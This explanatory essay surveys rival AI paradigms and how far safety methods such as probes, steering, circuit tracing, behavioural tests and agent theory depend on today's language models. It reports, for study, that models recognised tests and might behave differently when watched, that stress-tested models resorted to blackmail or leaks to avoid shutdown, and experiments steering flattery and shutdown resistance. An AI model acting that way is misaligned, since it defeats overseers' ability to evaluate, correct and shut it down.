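Symbolic programs already outperform language models at some kinds of reasoning. AAAI describes the solvers that engineers use to find errors in chip designs. These solvers can prove that no combination of inputs will produce a certain fault, while a language model can only make the fault seem unlikely. But they need a person, or now perhaps a language model, to state the problem in formal terms, and nobody has found a way to extend them to tasks like writing a letter or diagnosing an illness.

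Small neural networks have beaten much larger ones on the ARC puzzle benchmark. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer. It solved 45% of the original puzzles and 8% of a harder set, more than several leading language models at the time. It was trained for puzzles and can do nothing else. The result supports the claim that researchers had overlooked efficient designs, but it does not show that one of them could replace a general model.

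*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports on a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero released in October 2026. They say that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. LeCun's preferred design hides part of an image or video and trains a network to predict a summary of the missing part rather than every pixel, so the network can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. If the finding holds for many kinds of scene, it would be a good reason to expect more from this approach in robotics, though building a robot that can tidy a kitchen would still take further work.

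Companies founded on other approaches have not yet produced a rival to the leading language models for general work. Marcus co-founded Geometric Intelligence, which aimed to learn from less data. Uber bought the company in 2016, but its techniques did not displace deep learning. Chollet co-founded Ndea in 2025 to combine neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains the examples it has seen. According to CNIL's *From language models to world models*, Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, co-founded World Labs in 2024 to work on what she calls spatial intelligence. Its first product, Marble, generates three-dimensional scenes that a user can explore. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, so outsiders have little evidence by which to judge its approach.

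Most of these companies are too young for their lack of success to mean much. AMI is about a year old, and deep learning took decades to succeed. But being young doesn't show that an approach will work, since every failed approach was once young too. LeCun has at least made a testable claim. If world models are the better route to physical skill, robots that use them should be learning new household tasks with less practice than robots built on language models by the early 2030s.

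### Were the alternatives starved?

Critics of concentration have a strong precedent in deep learning itself. For most of the 1990s and 2000s it was a minority interest that depended on a few groups with unusual support. At Bell Labs, LeCun's team built convolutional networks that read the amounts on cheques, and by the end of the 1990s banks were using them on a large share of American cheques. In Switzerland, Jürgen Schmidhuber and his student Sepp Hochreiter developed the long short-term memory, a recurrent network that later became the standard method for speech and translation. Geoffrey Hinton had moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds long-term work.

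In 2004 the institute began a programme on neural computation, led by Hinton, with LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others as members. The grants were modest, and the regular meetings may have mattered as much as the money, since members had few other colleagues who thought the subject worth their time. When the organisers of NeurIPS rejected a workshop on deep learning in 2007, the group held its own meeting nearby. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

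The precedent supports small, long-term grants for unpopular ideas, though it is less clear that neglect delayed deep learning by much. The networks of the 1990s also lacked data and fast chips, and ten times the grant money in 1995 would not have bought a modern graphics chip. Neglect may have delayed the field by a few years in the 2000s, when the chips existed but hardly anyone used them for neural networks.

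Neglected ideas that eventually succeeded are also easier to remember than those that failed. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge as logical rules. It had patient funders, committed staff and a clear theory of what AI was missing. After nearly forty years and some 2,000 person-years of work, it had accumulated millions of rules but had not achieved general intelligence. Funders who back unpopular ideas should expect most of them to fall short too.

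The best-known critics of scaling are well funded today. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that his company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion. The investors included NVIDIA, whose chips the language models run on. By 2025 Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion, and Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which will pursue learning from experience. Chollet's statement that language models had taken all the money was closer to the truth in 2024 than it is now. The success of language models may even have helped these companies, by making investors willing to risk a billion dollars on AI research with no product in sight.

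These companies offer alternatives to large language models, but not to deep learning. AMI and World Labs train neural networks, mostly on the same chips as everyone else, and Ndea uses neural networks to guide its search. No company that does without neural networks has raised a comparable sum. Research output on older statistical methods stayed roughly level, while deep learning accounted for most of the growth. Whether this starved other approaches depends on how much money an approach needs before anyone can judge it. A few salaries are enough to develop a new kind of logic solver, but an idea that shows its value only in a training run of 10^25 operations needs tens of millions of dollars, and its inventor will have to persuade a company to try it.

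Fame also matters a lot. LeCun has a Turing Award, and Sutskever had helped build both AlexNet and GPT. A doctoral student with the same idea as LeCun could not raise a billion dollars, and would be competing for an academic post against people with papers on language models. Researchers could study how such students fare by comparing the grant applications and job prospects of people with similar records who work on different methods. AI may soon make their ideas easier to try. OpenAI's chief scientist expects a run of basic discoveries in how to train models, possibly as early as 2027, and Lorica notes that he expects AI to contribute. Systems that can write and test the code for an unusual method in an afternoon would help a lone researcher more than a large laboratory, if the researcher can afford them.

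## How much of AI safety research works only on today's kind of system?

AI safety research is meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through unintended behaviour or misuse. Most of it now studies large language models. If developers moved to another kind of system, only some safety methods would still work. A method's paradigm dependence is the degree to which it works only on systems built like today's.

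A safety method developed on language models may still work on other kinds of system. For example, a test of whether a system will help someone build a weapon is useful however the system works. The share of safety research that studies language models is therefore larger than the share that depends on them.

### What safety researchers study

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) deals mainly with general-purpose AI, defined to include language models, models that also handle images or robotic actions, and agents that carry out tasks on their own. Nobody seems to have directly counted how much safety work depends on language models, but several surveys count papers, people or money by type of work.

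Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They were studying whether safety research deals with racism, but their counts also show what safety researchers work on. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Of the 2,182 safety papers in total, 35% were about interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. Another 19% were about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and 18% were about training models to behave as intended.

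Only 37 papers, or 1.7%, were about agent foundations, the theory of goal-seeking agents in general. This topic's share fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, although the number of papers rose from six to about eight. The older statistical methods also lost share after 2012 without shrinking.

These counts depend heavily on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro had a language model label each paper from its title and abstract, and counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They put papers on the reliability of narrower models in another category, so the result was bound to lean towards large language models. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which selected its literature differently, found a good deal of work on safe reinforcement learning, which aims to keep an agent from doing damage while it explores.

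Two other surveys help to check the conference figures. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 67 active organisations had about 604 full-time technical safety staff. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a yearly guide to the field, lists papers and blog posts from December 2024 to November 2025 under each line of research. Adding up the entries gives these totals:

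| Type of work | Conference papers | Full-time staff | Papers and posts in the yearly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 122 | 202 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 524 | 100 | 183 |
| Theory | 37 | 12 | 65 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | no category | 1 | 5 |

Theory is much better represented in the last column, which has one theory entry for every three on interpretability, compared with one for about every twenty among conference papers. The yearly review defines theory more broadly, but it also includes blog posts, where theorists publish much of their work. Counting only conference papers therefore makes the field look more uniform than it is.

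The author guessed the staff figures from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Each organisation is in only one category, so all 40 people listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. Another 190 people are in a miscellaneous category. A commenter suggested the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. By the yearly review's estimate, more than 500 people at AI companies work on adjusting models' behaviour through training. Including them would nearly double the total, and almost all of the people added would be working on language models.

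The yearly review has its own errors. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry, some work appears under several headings, and one researcher found that the titles of the three outputs listed for his group were made up.

Ranking research areas by grant funding gives yet another order. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events and funding up to June 2026, lists about $96.7 million for evaluations and only $1.04 million for interpretability. It also lists $74 million for Safeguarded AI, a British government programme on formal guarantees, a subject with very few staff in the other surveys. The interpretability figure is misleading because companies pay many interpretability researchers directly and investors fund others, including those at Goodfire, a start-up that raised $50 million in equity, which the dataset counts separately.

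The figure for evaluations is probably too low as well. It includes only one grant, of $1.5 million, from Open Philanthropy, long the field's main donor. But *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) found that about $19 million, or 68%, of the $28 million Open Philanthropy had given for technical safety in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks.

Funders often ask for work on current systems. *Funding* (2026), a directory of grants, lists a Schmidt Sciences call offering $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect deceptive behaviour in language models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes projects to test whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks or other tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Companies make similar choices in their own research. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), 20%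 of company papers on generative AI concerned safety and reliability, compared with 14% of academic papers, and the company work focused on testing and alignment.

### What each method assumes

The list below ranks the main AI safety methods from most to least dependent on today's kind of system, based on what each method needs from the system. Nobody has measured this dependence across all of them.

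| Method | What the system must have | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | Reasoning in readable text | Very high |
| Tracing circuits | A network whose design researchers have analysed | High |
| Probes and steering | Internal states that researchers can record and change | Fairly high |
| Training on human feedback | Behaviour that training can adjust | Medium |
| Behavioural tests | Inputs and outputs | Low |
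| Formal guarantees on outputs | Outputs that a program can check against a specification | Low |
| Theory of agents | Goals, and choices that serve them | Very low |

Reading a model's written reasoning helps only while models reason in readable text.

Interpretability methods have different needs. A circuit is a group of parts in a network that together carry out one step of a calculation, and tracing one requires knowing exactly which parts pass information to which. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, points out that the formulas for circuits in transformers don't transfer directly to convolutional networks, even though circuit analysis began there.

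Smaller design changes can cause trouble too. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each input to a few specialised subnetworks. Researchers often study a network by activation patching, replacing one internal value with a value from another run and watching how the output changes. But the new value may also change which subnetworks the router picks later, so the researcher cannot easily tell whether the value or the new route changed the output. Many mixture-of-experts models are transformers, so circuit tracing can run into difficulty even while researchers still use transformers.

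Probes and steering don't require a full account of how a network works, but both require the network to represent the relevant concept in a form people can find. A probe is a simple classifier trained to tell from a network's internal states whether, for example, a statement is true. Steering adds a pattern to those states to change what the model does. The website *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists as one assumption behind steering that a model learns a "fundamentally humanish" set of concepts. If a future system's concepts were very different from ours, it might have no representation of deception for a probe to detect.

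In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The usual formula is

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. Developers then train the main model to produce answers with higher scores. The formula isn't specific to transformers or even to text, and in 2017 researchers used the technique on programs that played video games and controlled simulated robots. But this training requires a system that it can adjust. An expert system has no weights to adjust, so a person would have to rewrite its rules. If a system kept learning while in use, as Sutton wants, later experience could undo the training.

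Behavioural tests need only a system that responds to inputs. But most current tests consist of written questions and tasks, which researchers would have to adapt for a system that didn't use language. Some red-teaming attacks also rely on calculations inside a neural network. Researchers who use behavioural tests assume that a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Opus 4.6 found that the model recognised a test in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real traffic. This weakness has little to do with the transformer, since any system capable enough to recognise a test might behave differently during one.

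Formal guarantees can be almost independent of a system's design if they apply to its output. In one proposal, an AI system writes code or a plan for controlling a machine, together with evidence that it meets a formal specification. A separate checker blocks anything that fails. The checker doesn't need to know whether a transformer, a person or a logic program wrote the code or plan. However, somebody has to specify safety precisely and supply an accurate model of the world, which is much harder for medical advice than for a sorting program. Other guarantees depend more on the design. Some theorists try to prove that a training process will produce a safe system if it has enough good data, training time and network capacity, but such a proof would not apply to a system built without training.

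Agent theory relies on the fewest assumptions about how a system is built. It is supposed to apply to anything that pursues goals, whether it uses a transformer or a design nobody has invented yet.

Methods that look inside models rank just below reading written reasoning. Silva and Oduro found that 37.6% of safety papers analysed models' internals. Researchers have tried the same tools on several designs, so there is some evidence about how much of that work would be lost if the design changed.

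### Interpretability tools on recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three interpretability methods on Mamba and RWKV. Both are recurrent neural networks, which carry forward a compact summary of the text.

The first method was a form of steering. Paulo and colleagues used pairs of multiple-choice answers, one showing a certain behaviour and the other its opposite, and recorded the network's internal state for each. They then calculated

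steering vector = average state with the behaviour − average state without it

and added a multiple of this vector, usually between −3 and 3, while the model was answering. The seven behaviours included hallucination, refusal, flattery of the user and resistance to being shut down.

Steering worked on the recurrent models, but often less strongly than on transformers. It changed Mamba's probability of showing a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with at most 0.2 for BTLM, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text. For several behaviours, including flattery and refusal, it had little or no effect on either model. In a larger pair, RWKV responded to steering less than the transformer Llama 2 on some behaviours, though more consistently. In each case, Paulo and colleagues reported results for the layer where steering had the largest effect.

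The researchers also steered the compact summary itself, which has no counterpart in a transformer. A vector that contrasted "Use French" with "Write in English" made RWKV tell a story about dogs in French. Steering both the summary and the ordinary internal states had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects.

The second method, the tuned lens, decodes a model's provisional prediction of the next word from each layer. A simpler version, the logit lens, treats the internal state at a middle layer as if it were the final one. The tuned lens first applies a small correction learned separately for each layer. On Mamba and RWKV, as on transformers, the tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens at every layer, and the predictions improved steadily with depth. Mamba differed in that its early layers mostly decoded to the most recent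 input words. It uses the same table of numbers to encode and decode words, so a state that has barely changed decodes to the input.

The third test is the most relevant to safety. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and incorrectly when it contained Bob. They fitted probes to easy questions with Alice, then applied them to hard questions with Bob to see whether the probes could recover the right answer when the model gave the wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 11 tasks, different kinds of probe scored between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba and between 0.66 and 0.75 on the matching transformer.

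So on average the probes worked at least as well on the recurrent model, but scores varied widely between tasks. In both designs, most of the probes scored about 0.98 on judging sentiment but no better than chance on two of the arithmetic tasks. Paulo and colleagues also built a detector for when a model had switched from Alice's behaviour to Bob's, and it did slightly worse on Mamba. One version scored 0.79, compared with 0.84 on the transformer.

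Paulo and colleagues' results are good evidence that probes, lenses and steering don't depend on the transformer's attention mechanism. They did not test circuit tracing, which requires more knowledge of a model's design, and the largest model they tested had about 7 billion parameters.

### Features and circuits in two designs

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) examined whether different designs learn the same things by comparing a small Mamba model with Pythia, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature might respond to a punctuation mark or to a theme such as legal disputes.

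Wang, Ge and colleagues recorded when each feature was active over a million words and pieces of words, then found the Mamba feature whose activity best matched each Pythia feature. The average correlation was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. For comparison, matching Pythia with a second copy trained from a different random start gave an average of 0.76, and matching two autoencoders trained on the same copy of Pythia gave 0.81. Changing the whole design therefore made the match only slightly worse than retraining the same design did. Repeating the comparison with RWKV supported the same conclusion.

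The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as ones that respond to a particular word or digit. Complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The features that matter for safety, such as one for an intention to deceive, are likely to be complex, so the average may overstate how well the tools transfer for safety work. But complex features also matched less well between the two copies of Pythia, so the change of design was not the main cause of their weaker matches.

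Wang, Ge and colleagues then traced the circuit Mamba uses to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "Dalloway" after "Mrs Dalloway … Mrs". The circuit is similar in structure to the transformer's, but it often stores information about one word at the position of the next. A researcher who relied on experience with transformers might look for that information one position too early. This fits the ranking above, since the general idea of a circuit carried over but its details had to be worked out again.

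Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, repeated this kind of comparison over 10 million words and word fragments and found no systematic divergence between Mamba and Pythia. Nagaraj calls the evidence preliminary, and the models were again very small.

### Diffusion and latent reasoning

Sparse autoencoders needed more adjustment on text diffusion models, which fill in hidden words over several rounds. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, applied them to two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They had to choose whether to train the autoencoder on the hidden positions, the visible ones or both, and found that each of the first two options worked. They also had to reapply steering in each of 30 rounds.

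After these changes, the autoencoders produced features that people could understand, and steering often worked better than on ordinary language models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues scored steering by how much the intended concept increased, adjusted for changes in fluency. In the deepest layer they tested, the diffusion model Dream scored up to 0.38 and Qwen, an ordinary language model, scored −0.02, but Qwen did better in one middle layer. Diffusion may not make a model inherently easier to steer, because intervening 30 times gives a researcher more chances to push it in the desired direction.

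Models that reason without writing out their steps are a harder test. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, examined Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter transformer that passes its internal state through the same four blocks repeatedly before answering. They read the state after each block both with the logit lens and with the model's own final blocks, which normally turn the state into an answer.

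The two readings often disagreed. On arithmetic questions, the logit lens turned the fourth block's output into words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the final blocks turned it into digits. For the first block's output, the logit lens gave digits and the final blocks gave words such as "clarification". A researcher with only one of these tools could easily have concluded that part of the calculation was meaningless.

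Lu, Yang and colleagues also looked for signs that Huginn reasons in steps. If Huginn worked through a problem such as 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent before the answer, 7. In the 67 suitable problems that it answered correctly, the two became prominent at about the same time. Either the tools missed the steps or Huginn didn't take any. The second explanation is plausible, because Huginn was poor at arithmetic when it couldn't write out its steps. It solved at most 5% of a standard set of school problems that way, compared with 25% when it could.

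Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, got more encouraging results from two other designs, Coconut and CODI. Before answering, these designs feed an internal state back into the model six times, as if it were the next word. In one problem, a woman solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded the internal states and found 30, 40 and 70, the right numbers in the right order. Where models needed this hidden reasoning, the researchers could find a complete expected solution for 65% to 93% of the correct answers.

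When Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed all the hidden steps, the models almost always gave the same answers on two sets of logic problems. Anyone who had interpreted those steps as the models' reasoning would have been wrong, so researchers need to check that a model uses its hidden steps before interpreting them.

The study has two limitations for safety research. First, the models had learned from written solutions, with hidden steps gradually replacing written ones in Coconut's case, so it is not surprising that the hidden steps resembled written ones. A model rewarded only for correct answers might develop stranger methods. Second, the method Dilgren and Wiegreffe devised to recover a model's reasoning without knowing the solution in advance worked for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones, which are the cases safety researchers most need to understand.

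*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) tested similar designs with up to 8 billion parameters. It reports that probes could read the hidden steps, and that shifting those steps in directions the probes identified improved the models' answers without retraining.

### What all these systems have in common

Every model in these experiments is a neural network trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce error. Nearly all learned mainly from human writing. They also share design details that the tools depend on. The tuned lens works because each layer adds its contribution to a running total, so the state at a middle layer roughly approximates the final one. Mamba and RWKV also have this feature. The tools transferred partly because designers had replaced attention but kept much of the rest.

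Success across these designs is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a system built on other principles. The yearly review describes a small research programme on this problem, which assumes that probes and steering "will not transfer" if future AI runs on something very different, such as hardware that imitates nerve cells. This assumption rests on argument rather than experiment, and it may be too strong. Neuroscientists already train classifiers on recordings from living brains, which are very different from transformers. Probes may work wherever researchers can record internal states and label examples, although recording enough of those states could be difficult.

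Some systems would make a safety method both unusable and unnecessary. Nobody needs a probe to find out what information an expert system contains, because its rules are written down. A large set of rules can still behave in ways nobody foresaw, so its owners would still need behavioural tests and proofs. No system of this kind competes with language models at general tasks, so nobody has run the most important transfer experiment, which would test today's safety methods on one that does.

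### Theory for ideal agents

Agent theory has the opposite problem. It was supposed to apply to any powerful AI, but it may fit the systems people actually built rather badly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned to this mathematics in 2013, when nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. A typical ideal agent assigns a fixed value to every possible outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected value:

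expected value of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

A theorem about ideal agents applies to a language model only if the model behaves roughly like one. Developers never write a list of values into a language model, and rewording a question can change the model's choices. The ideal agent may also have unlimited time to calculate, which no real system has.

As language models improved, donors and researchers lost interest in theory that ignored them. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, foundations and strategy fall from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, though the first period contains only nine events. MIRI gave up technical research in 2024 to work on communications and policy.

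The fit may be improving, because companies now use reinforcement learning to train models to complete long tasks, which makes them more like agents. The yearly review lists 14 papers and posts on models' values and preferences, work based on the idea that language models develop coherent values as they grow. Theorists had long argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being shut down, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In 2025 Anthropic stress-tested 16 models, and *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that they resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid shutdown.

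That result matches the theory's prediction but doesn't confirm its explanation. Language models learn from text that includes many stories in which an AI resists being shut down, and a model might be imitating those stories without weighing up its goals. Researchers could test this by removing such stories from the training data and seeing whether the behaviour persists.

The relevance of agent theory also depends on developers building agents. LawZero, an organisation that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions and explains the world but pursues no goals. If it succeeds, a theory of goal-seeking agents will barely apply to the resulting system, even if that system is an ordinary transformer.

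## Should safety researchers concentrate on current systems or spread their effort?

Safety researchers who study today's language models are betting that the AI systems that matter most will be similar. That bet was risky in 2016 but is much safer now. How much effort the field should spend on other kinds of systems depends on how likely AI methods are to change, and on how much current safety work would still apply if they did.

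### Planning for known methods

Paul Christiano, who later led the alignment team at OpenAI, made the main argument for concentrating on current systems in 2016. He called a general AI "prosaic" if developers could build it without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought that aligning such systems, which means getting them to pursue what people want, should be the largest focus of alignment research, though he claimed only that the chance of anyone building one was above 10%.

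Christiano's reasoning was partly about timing. If general AI comes soon, it will probably be prosaic, because researchers will have had little time to discover a new approach. Work done now also matters more in that case, because there will be less time to do it later. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth about ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years. If the chance of that is 20%, the early case has a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the late case a weight of 0.8, so the early case deserves about 70% of researchers' attention even though it is only a quarter as likely.

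He also argued that not knowing the details hinders researchers less than people assume. Suppose every possible design needed its own solution, and the most likely design had a 40% chance of being the right one. Researchers who worked on that design would have a 40% chance of doing useful work, so knowing the right design in advance could make them at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as productive.

Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that they had come nowhere near proving it, and that strong evidence for their view would also be valuable because it would give developers a reason to consider other approaches or to coordinate.

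Ten years later, deep learning still produces the most capable systems. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) considers Christiano's forecast vindicated, but spends most of the essay attacking how alignment researchers used it. Christiano was less accurate about how the systems would be trained. He expected developers to rely on reinforcement learning, but they first trained models to predict human text and added large-scale reinforcement learning later. Anyone who had planned for reinforcement learning alone would have had to revise the plan, but not switch to a different family of methods.

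Existing systems also let researchers test their ideas. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* defends empirical work on the grounds that nearly all progress in deep learning came from experiments, often with crude tricks, and that progress in alignment will probably come the same way. This is plausible for faults that show up in tests but less convincing for deception, because a trick that makes a model safer and one that makes it better at hiding its faults could produce the same test results.

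Work on real models also has a drawback, because it can make them more capable. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how this happened with training on human feedback. OpenAI used the technique to train InstructGPT, and people preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. ChatGPT grew out of that work and brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano has since argued that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect. Ngo finds this hard to believe, given the InstructGPT result, but does not claim to know whether the faster progress was bad for the world.

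### Looking under the streetlight

Wentworth (2024) argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most safety researchers choose problems that are easy to study over problems whose solution might save humanity. He compared them to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth blames selection more than bad judgement. In the essay's example, Alice works on getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. After a few months she understands why this is hard but has no results, and she moves into policy. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He gets some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

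Attrition alone could shift a field toward easy problems, even if nobody decided that those problems mattered more. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 60% of those on hard problems give up or lose their funding, compared with 10% of those on easy ones. After three years, about 3 people would remain on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones.

He adds that many newcomers turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to approach it, and that company leaders favour whichever theory of safety lets them keep racing. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist and giving them their own community. He cites ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as a place where people were making progress on the central problems.

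Wentworth's essay assumes that most current work is misdirected and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. He concedes that selection would fill a field with easy problems even if those were the right ones to work on. A hostile reviewer replies below the essay that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensibly working on problems that people can solve. A friendlier reviewer praises his account of how researchers avoid hard problems, but thinks they can also do great work by following their curiosity.

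The streetlight joke leaves out the chance of finding anything in the dark. In an example where the keys have a 30% chance of being under the light and a 70% chance of being in the park, a search of the right place might succeed half the time under the light but only one time in twenty in the park. Looking under the light would then find the keys 15% of the time, compared with 3.5% for looking in the park. Wentworth needs to show that the right people would succeed much more often in the park.

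In the discussion that followed, he also exempted interpretability from most of the criticism. He said it might be on course to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as the field seemed to have. This exempts a lot of work, since interpretability was the biggest category of safety papers at the leading conferences. His complaint is therefore mainly about which questions researchers ask, and someone could take it seriously and still work on neural networks.

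### Preparing for brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimated that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance treat language models as being on a continuous path to superintelligence. He says many of them agree, when asked, that the algorithms might change first, but answer every other question about the future as if no change were coming.

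Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its learning algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building it fit into the genome, yet that one algorithm was enough for people to invent farming, physics and computers. It also doesn't depend on imitation the way language models do. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, and Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do the same. He concludes that a more powerful learning algorithm exists and that somebody will eventually work it out or reinvent it. In 2025 he guessed that this kind of general AI was 5 to 25 years away.

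For safety research, the most important part of his argument is how quickly he thinks the new approach could advance. Once it does anything impressive, he thinks superintelligence might take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research, and no more than about two calendar years. He also thinks training might need only one gaming graphics chip. If he is right, safety researchers could not keep working on language models and switch when the alternative looked promising, because they would then have almost no time left.

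Byrnes offers these numbers as guesses. The brain proves that another way of learning is possible, but not that anyone will find it soon or that a computer could run it with so little compute. A common objection is that somebody would already have found a method so much better. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely leap ahead like this, but cites a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases.

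Byrnes has changed his position somewhat. In the *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he withdrew his earlier statement that language models would plateau and said he supposed he would have been surprised by how much they could do. He still thought they struggled more the further a task was from anything people had written down. The open problems that AI has solved since then count against that view, but they don't refute his wider claim, because he is waiting for something else, such as an AI that founds a company and grows it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

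Preparing for changes to current systems takes less effort than planning for a wholly new design. *My research agenda and work* (2026) recommends predicting how developers will extend language models, for example with continuous learning and better control over their own long-term plans, and working on the problems those additions would cause. This approach covers the changes that companies have the strongest reasons to make. The essay acknowledges that it would help less if Byrnes is right.

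### Methods that fail together

Safety methods might also fail even if the design of AI systems stays the same. Nate Soares of MIRI expects that at some point an AI system's capabilities will suddenly start to generalise much better than its alignment does, and that this would break many of its existing safety properties at once. Nobody has observed such a jump on the scale he describes. But even without one, methods that rely on the same assumption will all fail if that assumption is false.

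Suppose three safety methods each have a 70% chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. Now suppose that all three assume a model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The assumption has an 80% chance of being true, and each method works 87.5% of the time when it is true and never when it is false. Each method still has a 70% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is only 80%. Adding more methods that rely on the same assumption can't raise it above 80%. Adding one that doesn't rely on it raises the total to 90%, even if that method has only a 50% chance of working.

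This is a good argument for using methods that make different assumptions, which is different from studying a variety of systems. A probe that reads a model's internal states can complement a behavioural test of the same model, while behavioural tests of two very different kinds of AI would still share the assumption about testing.

### Ideas with a second use

Lotfi and colleagues make a case for variety that doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. They borrow the biological term exaptation, for a trait that evolved for one function and later became important for another. In early mammals, bones that had been part of the jaw became part of the middle ear. Ideas can have second uses too. Bernhard Riemann's 1854 geometry had no physical application until general relativity sixty years later. The calculation behind backpropagation appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors, and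 Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks while trying to model political forecasting.

People can find a second use for an idea only if someone preserves it in the meantime. Lotfi and colleagues argue that ranking research by benchmark imposes an "exaptation tax", because ideas that score badly today may disappear before anyone finds a use for them. The long short-term memory, published in 1997, survived such a period as other researchers moved to support vector machines.

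They think the tax is most harmful in safety research. Researchers could measure progress in AI without agreeing on what intelligence is, because each task had its own correct answers, such as whether a photograph contains a bird. In their view, no task can settle whether a system is aligned, interpretable or safe, so people have to decide on the criteria by deliberation, and they still disagree. Decades of use showed that benchmark scores roughly tracked progress in capability, but nobody has shown that refusal rates or bias scores track safety similarly. A field that ranks papers by these scores anyway may settle on whichever measure caught on first and stop looking for a better one.

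Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks but make researchers' careers depend less on them. Conferences could use several scoring systems, such as one for novelty and another for benchmark results, and accept the best papers from each. They could choose by lottery among papers of nearly equal quality, and treat sharp disagreement between reviewers as a sign of an interesting idea. Lotfi and colleagues also call for long-term funding and protected venues for exploratory work, and for teaching researchers to question how their field judges success. Governments are starting to write benchmarks into regulation, which would make a bad measure much harder to replace.

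The obvious objection to critics of benchmark culture is that it has worked extremely well. They reply that it used ideas others had developed without its help, and that success in improving capabilities is not evidence about safety. The first point fits the history of neural networks, but the second goes too far. Sharing data and comparing results openly helped researchers in speech, vision and biology, and some of that benefit should extend to safety.

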